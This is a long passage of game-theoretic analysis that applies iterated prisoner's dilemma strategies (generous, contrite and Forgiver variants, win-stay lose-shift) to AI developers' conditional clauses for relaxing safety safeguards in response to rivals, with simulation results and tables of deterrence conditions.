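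Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2016), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, proved that two players who almost always copy each other can average anything between the payoff for mutual defection and the payoff for mutual cooperation, however small their error rates. With equal error rates and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, they average 2.25 because the four outcomes are equally common in the long run.

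AI developers may not make enough releases for the long-run result to matter. If both start by keeping their safeguards, the gap between the current share and the long-run share shrinks by the factor (1−q)(1−α−β) at each release. With strict tit-for-tat and error rates of 5%, the share takes about seven releases to fall halfway from 100% to 50%. It takes about 34 releases at 1% and almost 350 at 0.1%. Two developers who misread each other once in a thousand releases would probably never notice tit-for-tat's weakness. At 5%, they would keep their safeguards only about two-thirds of the time after ten rounds of responses.

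In the last two rows of the table, better detection makes strict developers keep fewer safeguards. When they miss 1% of real cuts instead of 20%, but still raise false alarms 5% of the time, the share of kept safeguards falls from 80% to 17%. At q = 1/3, it falls by only about two percentage points. A feud between strict players ends when one of them misses a cut, and these developers now rarely do. Inspections designed only to uncover lapses could therefore do harm if the developers who read the results never forgive. However, the calculation assumes that neither side ever cuts except in reply, so it leaves out the value of good detection in deterring a rival who would.

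Forgiveness shortens feuds. Suppose the clause-holder raises a false alarm and no further errors follow. With probability q it forgives, and no cuts follow. Otherwise it cuts, the rival forgives that cut with probability q or cuts in return, and the exchange continues until one side forgives. The average number of cuts is (1−q)/q, which is nine at q = 0.1 and two at q = 1/3. Under strict tit-for-tat, where q = 0, the cuts never stop.

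Most of the improvement therefore comes from the first small amount of forgiveness. At error rates of 5%, raising q from 0 to 0.1 increases the share of kept safeguards by 26 percentage points. Going from 0.1 to 1/3 adds about 15 more, and going from 1/3 to 2/3 adds only six. A clause-holder can get most of the benefit without forgiving as much as it safely can.

### The classical generosity bound

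Molander found that some unconditional generosity could repair tit-for-tat without exposing the generous player to exploitation. Szabó and Fáth credit him with the standard limit on how much:

q = min{1 − (T−R)/(R−S), (R−P)/(T−P)}.

The letters stand for the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. The limit is the smaller of the two terms, each of which covers a different way to exploit a generous player.

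A rival that cuts once while the clause-holder keeps gains T − R. At the next release the rival keeps again, but the clause-holder retaliates with probability 1 − q, which gives the rival S instead of R. The rival's expected loss is (1−q)(R−S), so it doesn't benefit from the cut as long as this loss is at least T − R, or equivalently q ≤ 1 − (T−R)/(R−S). The same limit applies to a rival that cuts at every other release, because it repeats the same trade.

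The other is permanent cutting. The clause-holder then records a cut at every release and forgives a share q of them, so the rival averages qT + (1−q)P, whereas it would have averaged R by keeping its safeguards. Permanent cutting gives the rival no advantage as long as q ≤ (R−P)/(T−P).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first term is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the second is 2/4 = 1/2, so the limit is 1/3. If a clause-holder forgave half of the cuts it recorded, a permanent cutter would average 3, the same as a rival that kept its safeguards. But a rival that cut once would gain 2 points and lose only 1.5 on average, so it would benefit from occasional lapses. As with strict tit-for-tat, a brief lapse is harder to deter than permanent cutting.

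In the version with b and c, T − R is c and R − S is b, so the first term, 1 − c/b, equals the second, (b − c)/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the clause-holder can forgive up to two-thirds of recorded cuts. This limit is twice as high as before because the rival now gains 1 point from a cut instead of 2, but still loses 3 from the reply.

Nobody has measured b or c for AI developers, and the limit on forgiveness depends heavily on them. If the benefit of a rival's safeguards were ten times the cost of one's own, a clause-holder could forgive up to 90% of recorded cuts. If it were only 1.2 times the cost, the limit would be about 17%. Even that much forgiveness would help. With error rates of 5%, two developers who forgave one recorded cut in six would keep their safeguards about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for two who forgave none.

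The classical bound also overstates how much forgiveness the clause-holder can safely offer. It assumes that the next release matters as much as this one and that errors are too rare to affect the rival's calculation. Impatience, misreading and late discovery all lower the limit.

Forgiving at random has an advantage over tit-for-two-tats, because a rival can't tell in advance which cut the clause-holder will forgive. But Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) point out in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* that policymakers tend to dislike rules with a random element. A developer seems unlikely to announce that it decided at random whether to respond to a rival's missing biosecurity filters.

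A developer can get much the same effect by answering every cut with a smaller one. Axelrod suggested returning "only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat". He mentioned a proposal that NATO automatically answer a Soviet mobilisation with one American division for every three Soviet ones. Suppose each developer answers a cut with one that is 90% as large. A false alarm then leads to cuts of 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, which add up to nine full cuts. Developers who forgive one recorded cut in ten at random make the same number on average. The threat to the rival is also the same if gains and losses are proportional to the size of the cut.

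OpenAI's condition that its relaxed safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's works in a similar way. If a rival had a clause with the same condition and both companies correctly judged whose safeguards were more protective, each response would be smaller than the last. But the condition sets no minimum for how much smaller, so a developer that stayed only slightly more protective than its rival would satisfy it, and a feud would still last many releases.

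### Strict players first, generous players later

The bound limits how far a single clause-holder can go. Other research examines which strategies spread through a population of many players when success makes a strategy more common. The best-known experiment is a simulation that the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1992. According to Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, Nowak and Sigmund drew 99 strategies at random, each a pair of probabilities for cooperating after cooperation and after defection. They then added tit-for-tat with a few errors, using probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. All 100 strategies began with equal shares of the population, and each share then grew or shrank according to the strategy's payoffs against the others.

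At first the strategy closest to permanent defection seemed certain to win, because the population had many players it could exploit. Once those players had nearly disappeared, the near-copy of tit-for-tat spread and displaced the defectors. It then declined, and after a much longer period a generous strategy took over the whole population. This strategy almost always cooperated after cooperation and cooperated about a third of the time after defection, which is the classical bound for the simulation's payoffs.

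The payoffs explain why strict reciprocity spreads before generosity does. Defectors who meet only each other earn 1 point per round. A strict reciprocator earns almost exactly the same against them and 2.25 against another strict reciprocator, so even a small group of strict players gains ground. A generous player who forgives a third of the time earns only about 0.67 against a defector, who never returns its cooperation, so it would do badly while defectors were common. Once strict players have displaced the defectors, generous players have the advantage. They earn close to 3 with each other and with strict players, while strict players earn only 2.25 among themselves. Defectors can't come back, because they average about 2.33 against a population that forgives a third of the time, which is less than the generous players earn with each other.

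Szabó and Fáth repeated the exercise with 225 strategies spread evenly over the range of possible values and found the same sequence in finer steps. A strategy that forgave 8% of defections replaced near-tit-for-tat, followed by strategies that forgave 15%, 22%, 29% and finally 36%. Generosity stopped rising there, about as close to 1/3 as the spacing of the strategies allowed.

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves reduced the simulation to three strategies: near-tit-for-tat, permanent defection and a generous strategy. They proved that the generous strategy can take over completely, but only from some starting mixtures and only if its forgiveness rate stays below a certain maximum. Above that maximum, a weaker form of cooperation may still survive. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (Dal Bó, 2012) allows any finite set of strategies. When players are very patient and make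 mistakes very rarely, unforgiving strategies earn less than forgiving ones, and the forgiving ones prevail from a wider range of starting points.

AI developers aren't a population in this sense. Only a handful are at the frontier, they choose their policies deliberately, and a company that picks a poor safeguard policy doesn't necessarily shrink. The order of events may still carry over, since it depends on how common real cuts are. A developer loses a lot by forgiving rivals that often cut safeguards on purpose. It loses little if its rivals mostly keep their safeguards, and the cuts it records are then more likely to be false alarms. This suggests that a clause could start strict and become more forgiving as the developer holding it gains confidence in its rivals, as long as it still deters deliberate cuts.

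### A tournament with noise

Axelrod's rerun with 1% misperception reused programs written for a game without errors. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, held a new computer tournament to test which strategies perform well when noise makes it hard to monitor the other player. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly. The strategies that did well were generous, cooperating more than their partners did. According to Rapoport and colleagues, two other tournaments after Axelrod's also failed to confirm tit-for-tat as the overall winner.

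The players who gave more than they received came out ahead. In any one pairing, a player who cooperates more than its partner earns less than that partner, but the two have fewer and shorter feuds, so both earn more than two strict players would. Over a whole tournament, these higher joint earnings outweigh the small losses to each partner.

That bargain is less attractive to a developer that mainly wants to finish ahead of one particular competitor, because it would be making sacrifices for cooperation that benefits the competitor slightly more than itself. Anthropic's argument that the developers with the weakest protections set the pace suggests that at least some companies worry about relative position. A generous clause suits a developer willing to fall slightly behind in exchange for a safer industry, but it may not suit one that believes it must win.

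Tournaments can't identify a single best way to forgive, because each result depends on which strategies entered. Bendor and colleagues showed that generosity helps against the strategies in their tournament, and Wu and Axelrod later compared it with contrition, the other main remedy for noise.

### Drift towards unconditional cooperation

The main weakness of generous tit-for-tat appears after it has worked well for a long time. When almost everyone cooperates, there are few defections to forgive, so a player who forgives a third of them behaves almost identically to one who forgives them all, and their payoffs are similar. Unconditional cooperators can then become more common by chance. Yi and colleagues write that this drift "eventually invites defectors", who would have failed against the original population but can exploit players who never retaliate. They describe this as a problem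 for tit-for-tat itself, and a generous population is already closer to unconditional cooperation.

Neill (2001) concluded in *Optimality Under Noise* that a good strategy needs some way to keep unconditional cooperators from spreading. His solution is to exploit them by starting to defect if the other side never retaliates, which earns more than cooperating unconditionally. Generous tit-for-tat doesn't do this. A player using it never deliberately defects against someone it records as cooperating, so it never finds out whether the other side would have retaliated.

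Win-stay lose-shift exploits unconditional cooperators. It did unexpectedly well in the simulations of *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), which allowed new strategies to arise by mutation. The strategy has little appeal for AI safety, since a developer following it would drop its safeguards because a rival was reliably careful.

Among AI developers, drift would probably happen inside a company. A developer that has never invoked its clause may stop paying people to track its rivals' safeguards. New managers may see the clause as a formality, or the company may commit to keeping its safeguards whatever happens. The published text stays the same, but a rival could reasonably doubt that anyone would still act on it.

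The donation game gives a rough idea of how much a rival can doubt a clause before the clause stops deterring it. Let y be the rival's estimate of the probability that the clause-holder would no longer respond to any cut, and let q be the share of recorded cuts that the clause-holder otherwise forgives. One cut saves the rival c, and the rival expects to lose (1−y)(1−q)b at the next release. With b = 3 and c = 1, a clause-holder that forgives a third of recorded cuts still deters the rival as long as y is below one half. If it forgives 60%, which is still under the classical limit of two-thirds, deterrence fails once y exceeds one-sixth.

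## Contrite tit-for-tat

A developer that applies its safeguard clause generously forgives deliberate cuts as often as accidental ones, which also reduces the penalty for cutting safeguards on purpose. Contrite tit-for-tat instead makes the developer that lapsed responsible for restoring cooperation. That developer keeps its safeguards at the next release and accepts one cut by its rival without retaliating.

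### Good and bad standing

The strategy depends on each player's standing, a record of whether its last cut was justified. Robert Sugden proposed it in a 1986 book on rights and cooperation. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give the rules for updating the record after each round:

- A player that keeps is in good standing, whatever it did before.
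- A player that cuts remains in good standing only if it was already in good standing and the other player was not.
- Any other cut puts the player in bad standing.

Both players start in good standing. A contrite player keeps unless it is in good standing and the other player is in bad standing, in which case it cuts. Robert Boyd's 1989 version, quoted in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* (Timmermans, 2021), works the same way. A player in bad standing can recover by cooperating once.

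Under these rules, a developer loses its standing for an unintended lapse just as it does for a deliberate cut, and it regains its standing the same way after either. The clause-holder therefore has to establish what its rival did and whether the rival had cause, but not the rival's motives. This is an advantage because motives are usually the hardest thing for an outsider to check.

The players need a long record, though. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that no fixed number of past moves is enough to work out standing. If two players have been cutting in turn for a long time, only the one who started it is in bad standing, and a player who remembers just the last few moves can't tell who that was.

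### How contrition repairs a lapse

Suppose both developers are contrite, and the rival means to keep its safeguards at the first release but fails.

| Release | Clause-holder | Rival | Standing afterwards (clause-holder, rival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps | Cuts by mistake | Good, bad |
| 2 | Cuts in reply | Keeps | Good, good |
| 3 | Keeps | Keeps | Good, good |

Under ordinary tit-for-tat, the rival would retaliate for the clause-holder's cut at release 3, and the two would keep retaliating in turn. A contrite rival does not retaliate, because the clause-holder was in good standing and had reason to make the cut.

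The lapse leads to two cuts in all, counting the lapse itself. If both developers instead played generous tit-for-tat, the average would be 1/q, which is three cuts at q = 1/3 and ten at q = 0.1. A generous pair would have to forgive half of all recorded cuts to do as well as a contrite pair. If each developer lapses at 5% of the releases at which it means to keep, and nobody misreads anything, contrite developers keep their safeguards about 91% of the time. Generous developers with q = 1/3 manage about 86%. (These figures follow from the standard model.)

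Only the developer that lapsed has to be contrite. If the clause-holder plays ordinary tit-for-tat, it cuts its safeguards at release 2, sees that the rival kept its own, and restores them at release 3. If instead the clause-holder is contrite and the rival that lapsed plays tit-for-tat, the rival retaliates against the clause-holder's response to the lapse, and the repair fails. A developer can therefore adopt the useful part of the strategy, contrition after its own lapses, even if its rival does not, and it needs to know only whether its own safeguards were in place.

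A rival that makes a deliberate cut against a contrite clause-holder gains and loses exactly what it would against strict tit-for-tat, so the same conditions deter it (δb ≥ c in the donation game). Generosity could not match this, because with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 the classical bound lets a clause-holder forgive only a third of recorded cuts, less than the half it would need.

Accepting the reply must also be worthwhile for a developer in bad standing. In the donation game, if it keeps its safeguards while the other side cuts, it loses c now and gains b at the next release, when the other side restores its own. If it cuts again, it saves c but remains in bad standing and faces another reply. The condition for accepting is again δb ≥ c, so any developer patient enough to be deterred from cutting will also accept the reply.

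Contrition also makes the threat to retaliate more believable. Boerlijst and colleagues show that a tit-for-tat player does better by overlooking a defection than by retaliating, because retaliation starts a feud. A rival that knows this might doubt the threat. A contrite player risks nothing by retaliating against a contrite rival, since it keeps its good standing and the rival won't retaliate in turn. Sugden used this kind of reasoning to show that contrite tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative can spread once everyone uses it. The proof assumes that players occasionally fail to make the move they intended but always agree on what each of them did.

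### Why contrition fails after a false alarm

Suppose now that both developers keep their safeguards at the first release, but the clause-holder wrongly records a cut by the rival. Nobody makes another mistake.

| Release | Clause-holder | Rival | What the clause-holder believes | What the rival believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps | Keeps | The rival cut without cause | Both kept |
| 2 | Cuts | Keeps | Its own cut was justified, and the rival has made amends | The clause-holder cut without cause |
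| 3 | Keeps | Cuts | The rival cut without cause again | Its own cut was justified, and the clause-holder has made amends |
| 4 | Cuts | Keeps | Its own cut was justified, and the rival has made amends | The clause-holder cut without cause again |

The retaliation continues as it does between two tit-for-tat players. Both developers follow the rules, and each sees the other apparently making amends every second release. But neither ever believes that it is in bad standing, so neither accepts a cut without retaliating. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that contrite tit-for-tat cannot persist once players also misperceive each other's moves.

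Political scientists see the same problem in conflicts between states. *Don't Look Back in Anger* describes adversaries who disagree about the history of their quarrel. Neither will apologise, because "each side thinks they are owed an apology". Most formal theories of cooperation can't represent this situation, since they assume both players know the same history.

A shared record would therefore help contrition more than additional goodwill would. OpenAI's clause is a small step toward one, because it requires OpenAI to publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its safeguards. A wrongly accused rival would then at least learn of the accusation and could dispute the evidence before responding.

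Yi and colleagues propose a strategy that does not use standing. A player normally plays tit-for-tat, but after noticing its own error, it does the opposite of the other side's last move until both cooperate again. It returns to tit-for-tat early if the other side defects twice in a row while the player cooperates. A player can announce this plan in advance without inviting exploitation.

However, this repair is slower and harsher than contrition's. If both players use the strategy and one lapses, that player cuts a second time on purpose, and the two make four cuts in all before both keep again at the fourth release. An AI developer could hardly explain to the public why it had followed an accidental lapse with an intentional one. The strategy also recovers from misreadings, but slowly, and only if they are much rarer than errors of execution.

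### Tournaments and simulations

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares contrition with the other two main remedies for noise, generous tit-for-tat and Pavlov (win-stay lose-shift), using the field from Axelrod's second tournament. *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)* (Axelrod, 1993) describes a program that runs all of the tournament's 63 rules with an adjustable amount of noise. Wu and Axelrod studied random errors in carrying out a choice, which correspond to unintended lapses, not to false alarms.

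They combined tournaments with theoretical analysis and an ecological simulation, in which successful rules become more common, as in Nowak and Sigmund's. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Once the other players had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without risking exploitation. Pavlov was not robust.

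The first two results probably differ because of who restores cooperation after a mistake. A player that has not adapted to noise will retaliate even against justified retaliation, so another player has to forgive it. Players that have adapted can correct their own mistakes, so generosity towards them adds little and gives exploiters an opportunity. On this evidence, an AI developer whose rivals have never considered noise would do better to start with some generosity.

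The choice of opponents affects such results, as it did in the earlier tournaments. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reports that several lesser-known entries from that tournament do well under noise.

Boerlijst and colleagues let strategies evolve instead of choosing the competing strategies in advance. They started from a population that always defected, introduced random mutants that could take standing into account, and had players carry out the wrong move one time in a thousand. They ran 100 simulations with a high temptation to defect (T = 5.5) and 100 with a low one (T = 3.5), keeping the other payoffs at 3, 1 and 0.

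| Where the population settled | T = 5.5 | T = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants | 79 | 71 |
| Remorse or close variants | 21 | 0 |
| Pavlov or close variants | 0 | 20 |
| Weakling or close variants | 0 | 9 |

The strategy Remorse is similar to contrite tit-for-tat but less trusting. It cooperates only when it is in bad standing or when both players cooperated in the previous round. Another strategy, Weakling, cooperates only when it is in bad standing, so two players using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

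Contrite tit-for-tat won most of the runs, although it and its closest competitor, Remorse, earn the same against each other. Boerlijst and colleagues attribute its lead over Remorse to the larger number of variants that do about equally well alongside it. They also found that contrite tit-for-tat spreads among defectors as easily as tit-for-tat does, while generous tit-for-tat and Pavlov both do poorly among them. A developer that distrusts its industry could therefore start with contrition without waiting for its rivals to improve.

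In 2009, Christian Hilbe published an objection titled *Contrition does not ensure cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. The claim is compatible with Sugden's proof, which concerns a population that already uses contrite tit-for-tat and does not show that a population will adopt it. Permanent defection passes the same stability test. The nine runs that ended with Weakling also fell well short of full cooperation, although every player could have used standing to do better.

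Two student papers from Delft University of Technology tested contrition in other settings. Timmermans argued that no opponent can exploit contrite tit-for-tat, even under noise. In his simulations, two contrite players cooperated about as often as two generous players who retaliated against 80% of defections. The standing rules imply more cooperation than this, because they lead to two cuts per lapse, the same number as when generous players retaliate against only half of defections. The simulations may therefore understate how well contrition works.

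In *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, Gevers placed players on a grid where they needed energy to survive and gained or lost it by playing their neighbours. Very generous strategies did well when there was noise. Contrite behaviour was the most successful when mistakes were more likely or when there were more potential defectors.

### The incentive to admit a lapse

In the model, everyone sees a lapse and knows who caused it, but a real developer often learns of its own lapse before anyone else does, and may be the only one that ever finds out. To be contrite, it has to tell its rivals what failed, restore the safeguards, and tolerate a limited response. OpenAI's explanation that it had underestimated its model and was not monitoring it partly does the first of these. Under the rules for standing, rivals would not have to decide whether to believe the explanation, because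 OpenAI would regain its standing by keeping its safeguards at the next release and not retaliating against any response.

A contrite clause would prevent OpenAI from treating a rival's weaker safeguards as a new trigger when they are a response to OpenAI's own lapse. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework makes no such exception.

Getting developers to admit lapses is the harder problem, because an admission can become evidence in a lawsuit or an investigation and may drive away customers. If rivals respond as severely to admitted lapses as to those they discover themselves, a developer that cares only about its own payoff will stay silent and hope they notice nothing.

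A clause-holder could encourage rivals to admit lapses by answering admitted ones with a smaller cut in its own safeguards. But a rival could then cut on purpose, call it an accident, and receive the smaller reply. The donation game shows how much smaller the reply can be before this becomes attractive. In an example with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, a full reply lowers the rival's payoff by 2.7, and the clause-holder fails to detect 20% of cuts.

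| Rival's choice after a cut | Expected cost to the rival |
|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0.8 × 2.7 = 2.16 |
| Admit it and receive a full reply | 2.7, plus legal and commercial costs |
| Admit it and receive half a reply | 1.35, plus legal and commercial costs |

If the clause-holder halves its reply to an admitted lapse, an honest developer gains by admitting one as long as the legal and commercial costs of doing so are below 0.81. A developer that deliberately cuts safeguards and then falsely apologises saves only 1 and loses at least 1.35, so it ends up worse off. The clause-holder could reduce its reply to about 37% of the full one before deliberate cuts became worthwhile, even if the developer lost nothing else by admitting them.

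The result depends on detection. If the clause-holder missed half of all cuts, a developer that stayed silent would also lose 1.35 on average, and answering an admitted cut with half a reply would no longer give anyone a reason to come forward. Outside assessors could encourage admissions even if they found few lapses, because a developer that expects them to find its lapse has less to gain from hiding it. They could also confirm that the developer had restored its safeguards, which is the part of contrition rivals most need to see.

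False alarms still require some generosity, since an innocent developer has nothing to admit. If it suspects that a rival cut safeguards because of a false alarm, it could end the cycle of retaliation by not cutting its own in return. It should not have to confess to a lapse that never happened, since that would expose it to the legal costs of a real lapse and leave a false entry in the record.

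## Win-stay lose-shift and the effect of staggered releases

Contrition fails after a false alarm because the two developers remember different histories. Win-stay lose-shift, which many theorists call Pavlov, can restore cooperation after a false alarm without settling who was at fault. A player repeats its last move after a win (one of the two higher payoffs, T or R) and switches after a loss (P or S).

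| Own last move | Other's last move | Payoff | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | R, a win | Keep |
| Keep | Cut | S, a loss | Cut |
| Cut | Keep | T, a win | Cut |
| Cut | Cut | P, a loss | Keep |

A developer using win-stay lose-shift keeps its safeguards if both developers made the same move last time, and cuts them if the moves differed.

### Recovery from a mistake

Suppose both developers use the rule, and the rival lapses by mistake at the first release.

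| Release | Clause-holder | Rival | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps | Cuts by mistake | The rival lapses |
| 2 | Cuts | Cuts | The clause-holder lost by keeping and switches; the rival won by cutting and repeats |
| 3 | Keeps | Keeps | Both lost by cutting and switch |

The lapse leads to three cuts in all, compared with two between contrite players. After a false alarm, the repair takes one release longer. The clause-holder wrongly records a cut and responds with a real one, while the rival keeps its safeguards. At the next release both cut, the clause-holder because it gained by cutting and the rival because it lost by keeping its safeguards. Both then keep their safeguards again, after three cuts in all, whereas contrite players would go on retaliating.

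If developers misread each other at 5% of releases in either direction, two players using win-stay lose-shift keep their safeguards about 86% of the time. Strict tit-for-tat manages 50% at those error rates, and generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 manages 92%. (The figure for win-stay lose-shift follows from the rule, in the same way as the earlier ones.)

The repair depends on both sides using the same rule. If the rival that lapsed plays tit-for-tat, it keeps its safeguards at the second release, because the clause-holder kept its own at the first. The clause-holder cuts its safeguards at the second release and gains from it, so it cuts again at the third, where the rival retaliates by cutting too. This starts a three-release cycle in which each developer cuts twice and keeps once. A contrite rival ends up in the same cycle.

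### The 1993 simulations

Win-stay lose-shift became well known through Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*. In their 1992 simulation, players could respond only to the other side's last move. In this paper, players could also respond to their own last move, so each strategy consisted of four probabilities of cooperating, one after each of the payoffs R, S, T and P. In this notation, tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and win-stay lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1).

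*Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) describes 40 simulations that Nowak and Sigmund ran, each starting with a population that cooperated at random half of the time. About once every hundred generations, they added a few players with a randomly chosen new strategy, and strategies that earned more became more common. In more than 80% of the simulations, a strategy close to win-stay lose-shift eventually took over.

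Win-stay lose-shift seldom arrived early. In one run, defectors dominated for about 92,000 generations, until a near-copy of tit-for-tat displaced them. Generous tit-for-tat then replaced it, the population became more and more forgiving, and defectors returned. Tit-for-tat had to drive them out a second time before a near-copy of win-stay lose-shift took over and lasted for the rest of the run.

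Nowak and Sigmund attributed this success to two advantages over tit-for-tat. The strategy corrects occasional mistakes, and it exploits unconditional cooperators, which stops the drift towards unconditional cooperation that undermines generous populations. A player that defects by accident against someone who never retaliates scores well and so keeps defecting. Wu and Axelrod reached their less favourable verdict using a different test, in which the strategy played against a fixed set of programs.

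### When a deliberate cut pays

In the donation game, a rival that cuts once and then follows the rule again saves c at that release. At the next release both developers cut, so the rival gets 0 instead of b − c. After that both keep. The rival therefore has no reason to cut as long as

δ(b − c) ≥ c.

If the future counts fully (δ = 1), the condition becomes b ≥ 2c, whereas tit-for-tat only requires δb ≥ c. The conditions differ because a rival making amends to a tit-for-tat player maintains its own safeguards while the other side cuts, but under win-stay lose-shift it cuts too and saves c a second time. With b = 3 and c = 1, win-stay lose-shift deters a cut if δ is at least 1/2, and tit-for-tat does so if δ is at least 1/3. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a rival that cuts once against win-stay lose-shift gains 2 and then loses 2δ, so cutting is worthwhile whenever δ is below 1.

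A rival that always cuts its safeguards exploits the clause-holder at every second release. The clause-holder keeps its safeguards, loses, and switches to cutting. Both then do badly, so the clause-holder switches back. The rival averages b/2 per release. When b ≥ 2c, the same threshold as before, this is no better than the b − c it would get from mutual restraint.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a constant defector playing against win-stay lose-shift averages exactly 3, as much as a cooperator. This probably explains why the successful strategy in the 1993 run cooperated only about 95% of the time after both sides had defected, rather than always. The difference was enough to leave a constant defector slightly worse off. Brembs notes that such near-copies of the rule can resist constant defectors, although the exact rule loses to them.

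Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, found the same threshold in finite populations whose members make mistakes. Win-stay lose-shift competed with tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and constant defection. It won if b was more than twice c, and constant defection won otherwise. Tit-for-tat never won, but without it the threshold rose to at least three times c. When players meet win-stay lose-shift half the time and constant defection the other half, win-stay lose-shift does better than constant defection only if b exceeds 3c. Tit-for-tat lowers the threshold by first displacing constant defectors.

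Imhof and colleagues also added a generous player that forgave a third of defections. At b = 2c, their population spent 49% of the time in the generous strategy, 46% in constant defection and only 5% in win-stay lose-shift. At b = 2.5c, it spent 93% of the time in win-stay lose-shift. A developer that is unsure whether its rival's safeguards are worth twice the cost of its own would therefore take a considerable risk by using win-stay lose-shift.

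### Developers that take turns

All of these results assume that both players choose at the same moment, but AI developers usually release their models at different times, and the second to release can often see what the first did. Nowak and Sigmund studied the game in which players take turns in *The alternating prisoner's dilemma* (1994). They found that evolution led towards generous tit-for-tat instead of win-stay lose-shift, which could succeed only with a longer memory.

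The table traces one mistake under win-stay lose-shift and under another strategy, Forgiver. Forgiver keeps its safeguards unless it kept them last time and the other side cut. In that case it cuts once and then goes back to keeping them, even if the other side has cut again.

| Release | Developer | Win-stay lose-shift | Forgiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clause-holder | Keeps | Keeps |
| 2 | Rival | Cuts by mistake | Cuts by mistake |
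| 3 | Clause-holder | Cuts | Cuts |
| 4 | Rival | Keeps | Keeps |
| 5 | Clause-holder | Cuts | Keeps |
| 6 | Rival | Cuts | Keeps |
| 7 | Clause-holder | Keeps | Keeps |
| 8 | Rival | Cuts | Keeps |

Neill gives both sequences. Under win-stay lose-shift, releases 3 to 8 repeat until another error occurs, and four of every six releases have weakened safeguards. When the players move simultaneously, both respond to the same pair of moves, so they switch together, but when they take turns, one of those moves has changed by the time the other player responds, so they don't return to mutual cooperation.

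Forgiver, by contrast, recovers from a mistake when players take turns, but when they move simultaneously, one mistake sets off the same alternating retaliation as in tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players do worse in the short run when they take turns, because after one error each copies the other's last cut, so every release has weakened safeguards instead of every second one.

Real release schedules lie somewhere between the alternating and simultaneous games. A developer that studies its rival's latest model before settling its own safeguards is playing the alternating game. If it has to settle them months before release, it may not know what the rival is about to do, and the simultaneous game fits better. Generous tit-for-tat is less sensitive to this difference in timing. Nowak and Sigmund found that players who respond only to the other side's last move earn the same overall in both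 games, so the earlier long-run figures for generous players still hold.

### When Forgiver succeeds

In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) tested all 26 strategies that a machine with one or two internal states can carry out, including tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, unconditional cooperation and constant defection. In the main case, each player made 100 moves per game and made the wrong move 5% of the time without noticing. With b = 3 and c = 1, two players who always cooperated without error would have earned 200 each.

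Two Forgivers averaged 174.8. Two win-stay lose-shift players averaged 106.5, barely more than two tit-for-tat players, who averaged 104.5. The researchers then started populations from 10,000 random mixtures of the 26 strategies and let the more successful strategies spread. The table gives the share of starting mixtures that led to each outcome. Grim, one of the strategies, cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever.

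| Benefit b (with c = 1) | Alliance led by Forgiver | Grim | Constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 52% | 15% |
| 3 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 4 | 90% | 7% | 2% |
| 5 | 93% | 3% | 1% |

At b = 3, Forgiver made up about 83% of the final population, alongside six other strategies, including tit-for-tat and several that cooperate almost unconditionally. Outcomes were similar with error rates of 1% and 10% and with shorter and longer games, although frequent errors could make the cooperative outcome much less likely.

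For very long games, Zagorsky and colleagues derived the condition under which constant defectors cannot invade a population of Forgivers. If ε is the probability of making the wrong move, it is

b/c > (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε).

The benefit must be at least 2.05 times the cost when ε is 1%, about 2.3 times at 5%, and 2.6 times at 10%. Without errors the threshold is 2, as it is for win-stay lose-shift, because the rival can cut twice, saving 2c, and lose b only once. After the clause-holder has answered one cut, it will restore its safeguards at its next release regardless of what the rival does in between, so the rival loses nothing by making a second cut at that point.

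Forgiver handles false alarms better than contrition does. If the clause-holder wrongly records a cut and responds, the rival answers once, and then both resume their safeguards. There are two cuts in total, and neither side has to admit fault or agree on what happened. An unintended lapse results in two cuts in total if the developer that lapsed notices it, and three if it doesn't, because it then mistakes the rival's reply for an unprovoked cut and answers it.

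### Newer work on alternating games

In *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022) identified all the strategies that can sustain full cooperation between players who take turns and remember only each side's last move. Each of these strategies leaves the other player no reason to change its own. Without errors, the same strategies work whether players move simultaneously or in turn. With errors, far fewer work, and all of those are partly random. They always cooperate after the other side cooperated, and cooperate with some probability between 0 and 1 after both have defected.

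One of these strategies is generous tit-for-tat. At the other end of the range is a random version of Forgiver, which the researchers call stochastic firm-but-fair. It always cuts after the other side has exploited it. After both have cut, it keeps its safeguards with probability

((1 − 2ε)b − c) / ((1 − 2ε)(b + εc)).

With b = 3, c = 1 and errors in 5% of moves, the probability is about 62%. At b = 1.5 it falls to about 25%. The rival's second cut is now risky because the clause-holder might go on cutting, so the strategy can work even when b is less than twice c.

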